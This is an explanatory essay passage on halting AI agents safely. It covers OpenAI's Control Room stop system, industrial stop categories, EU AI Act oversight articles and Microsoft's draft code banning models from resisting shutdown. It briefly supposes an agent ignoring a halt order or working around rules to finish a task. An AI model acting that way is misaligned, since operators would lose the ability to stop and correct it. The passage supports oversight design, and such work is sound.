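OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model workload on the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If the system goes down, model output stops too. Robinson's track circuit works on the same principle.

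The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, so they are only the last part of the time condition in the second section. An agent that makes two tool calls a second could make 70 more before it stops. Thirty-five seconds is still quick enough for many purposes, and a halt that works when other systems fail is valuable.

Stopping an agent partway through a task does not by itself leave a safe state. In the original database move, the agent could stop within 35 seconds while the company's data stayed at risk for hours. This matters less in research, where models should have little effect on the outside world. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI overview dated 18 November 2026, includes the use of sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, to contain models during research. If a company used a similar system for its customers' agents, a failure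 of the central system could interrupt thousands of payments and database moves at once.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for industrial machines, includes one stop category that cuts power immediately and another that keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop. An agent could have both. In the database example, a controlled stop might give the agent 30 minutes to finish the comparison before the immediate stop takes over. The operator would skip the controlled stop if the agent itself seemed to be the danger.

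### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a safe result. Article 14 covers human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires these systems to be robust and gives backup or fail-safe plans as one optional way to achieve this.

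The Act does not define a safe state, so a developer has to define one for each task. An agent that moves customer records for a shop is probably not high-risk under the Act, in which case neither article applies to it.

As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Developers can check the consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.

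Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, covers how a model behaves, not the state it leaves behind. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model should therefore fail a task rather than complete it by working around the rules. Microsoft is not yet training models on the draft. According to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026), it plans to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it from 2027.

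An agent should fail a task rather than break the rules, but failing halfway through has very different results from failing before starting. A ban on resisting shutdown also makes cleaning up harder, because an agent that keeps working for 20 minutes after a halt order to leave the data in good condition looks much like one that is ignoring the order. The operator can avoid this ambiguity by stating in the order whether the agent may continue to a checkpoint and for how long, and by assigning the job of undoing partial work to a separate program that still runs after the agent has stopped.
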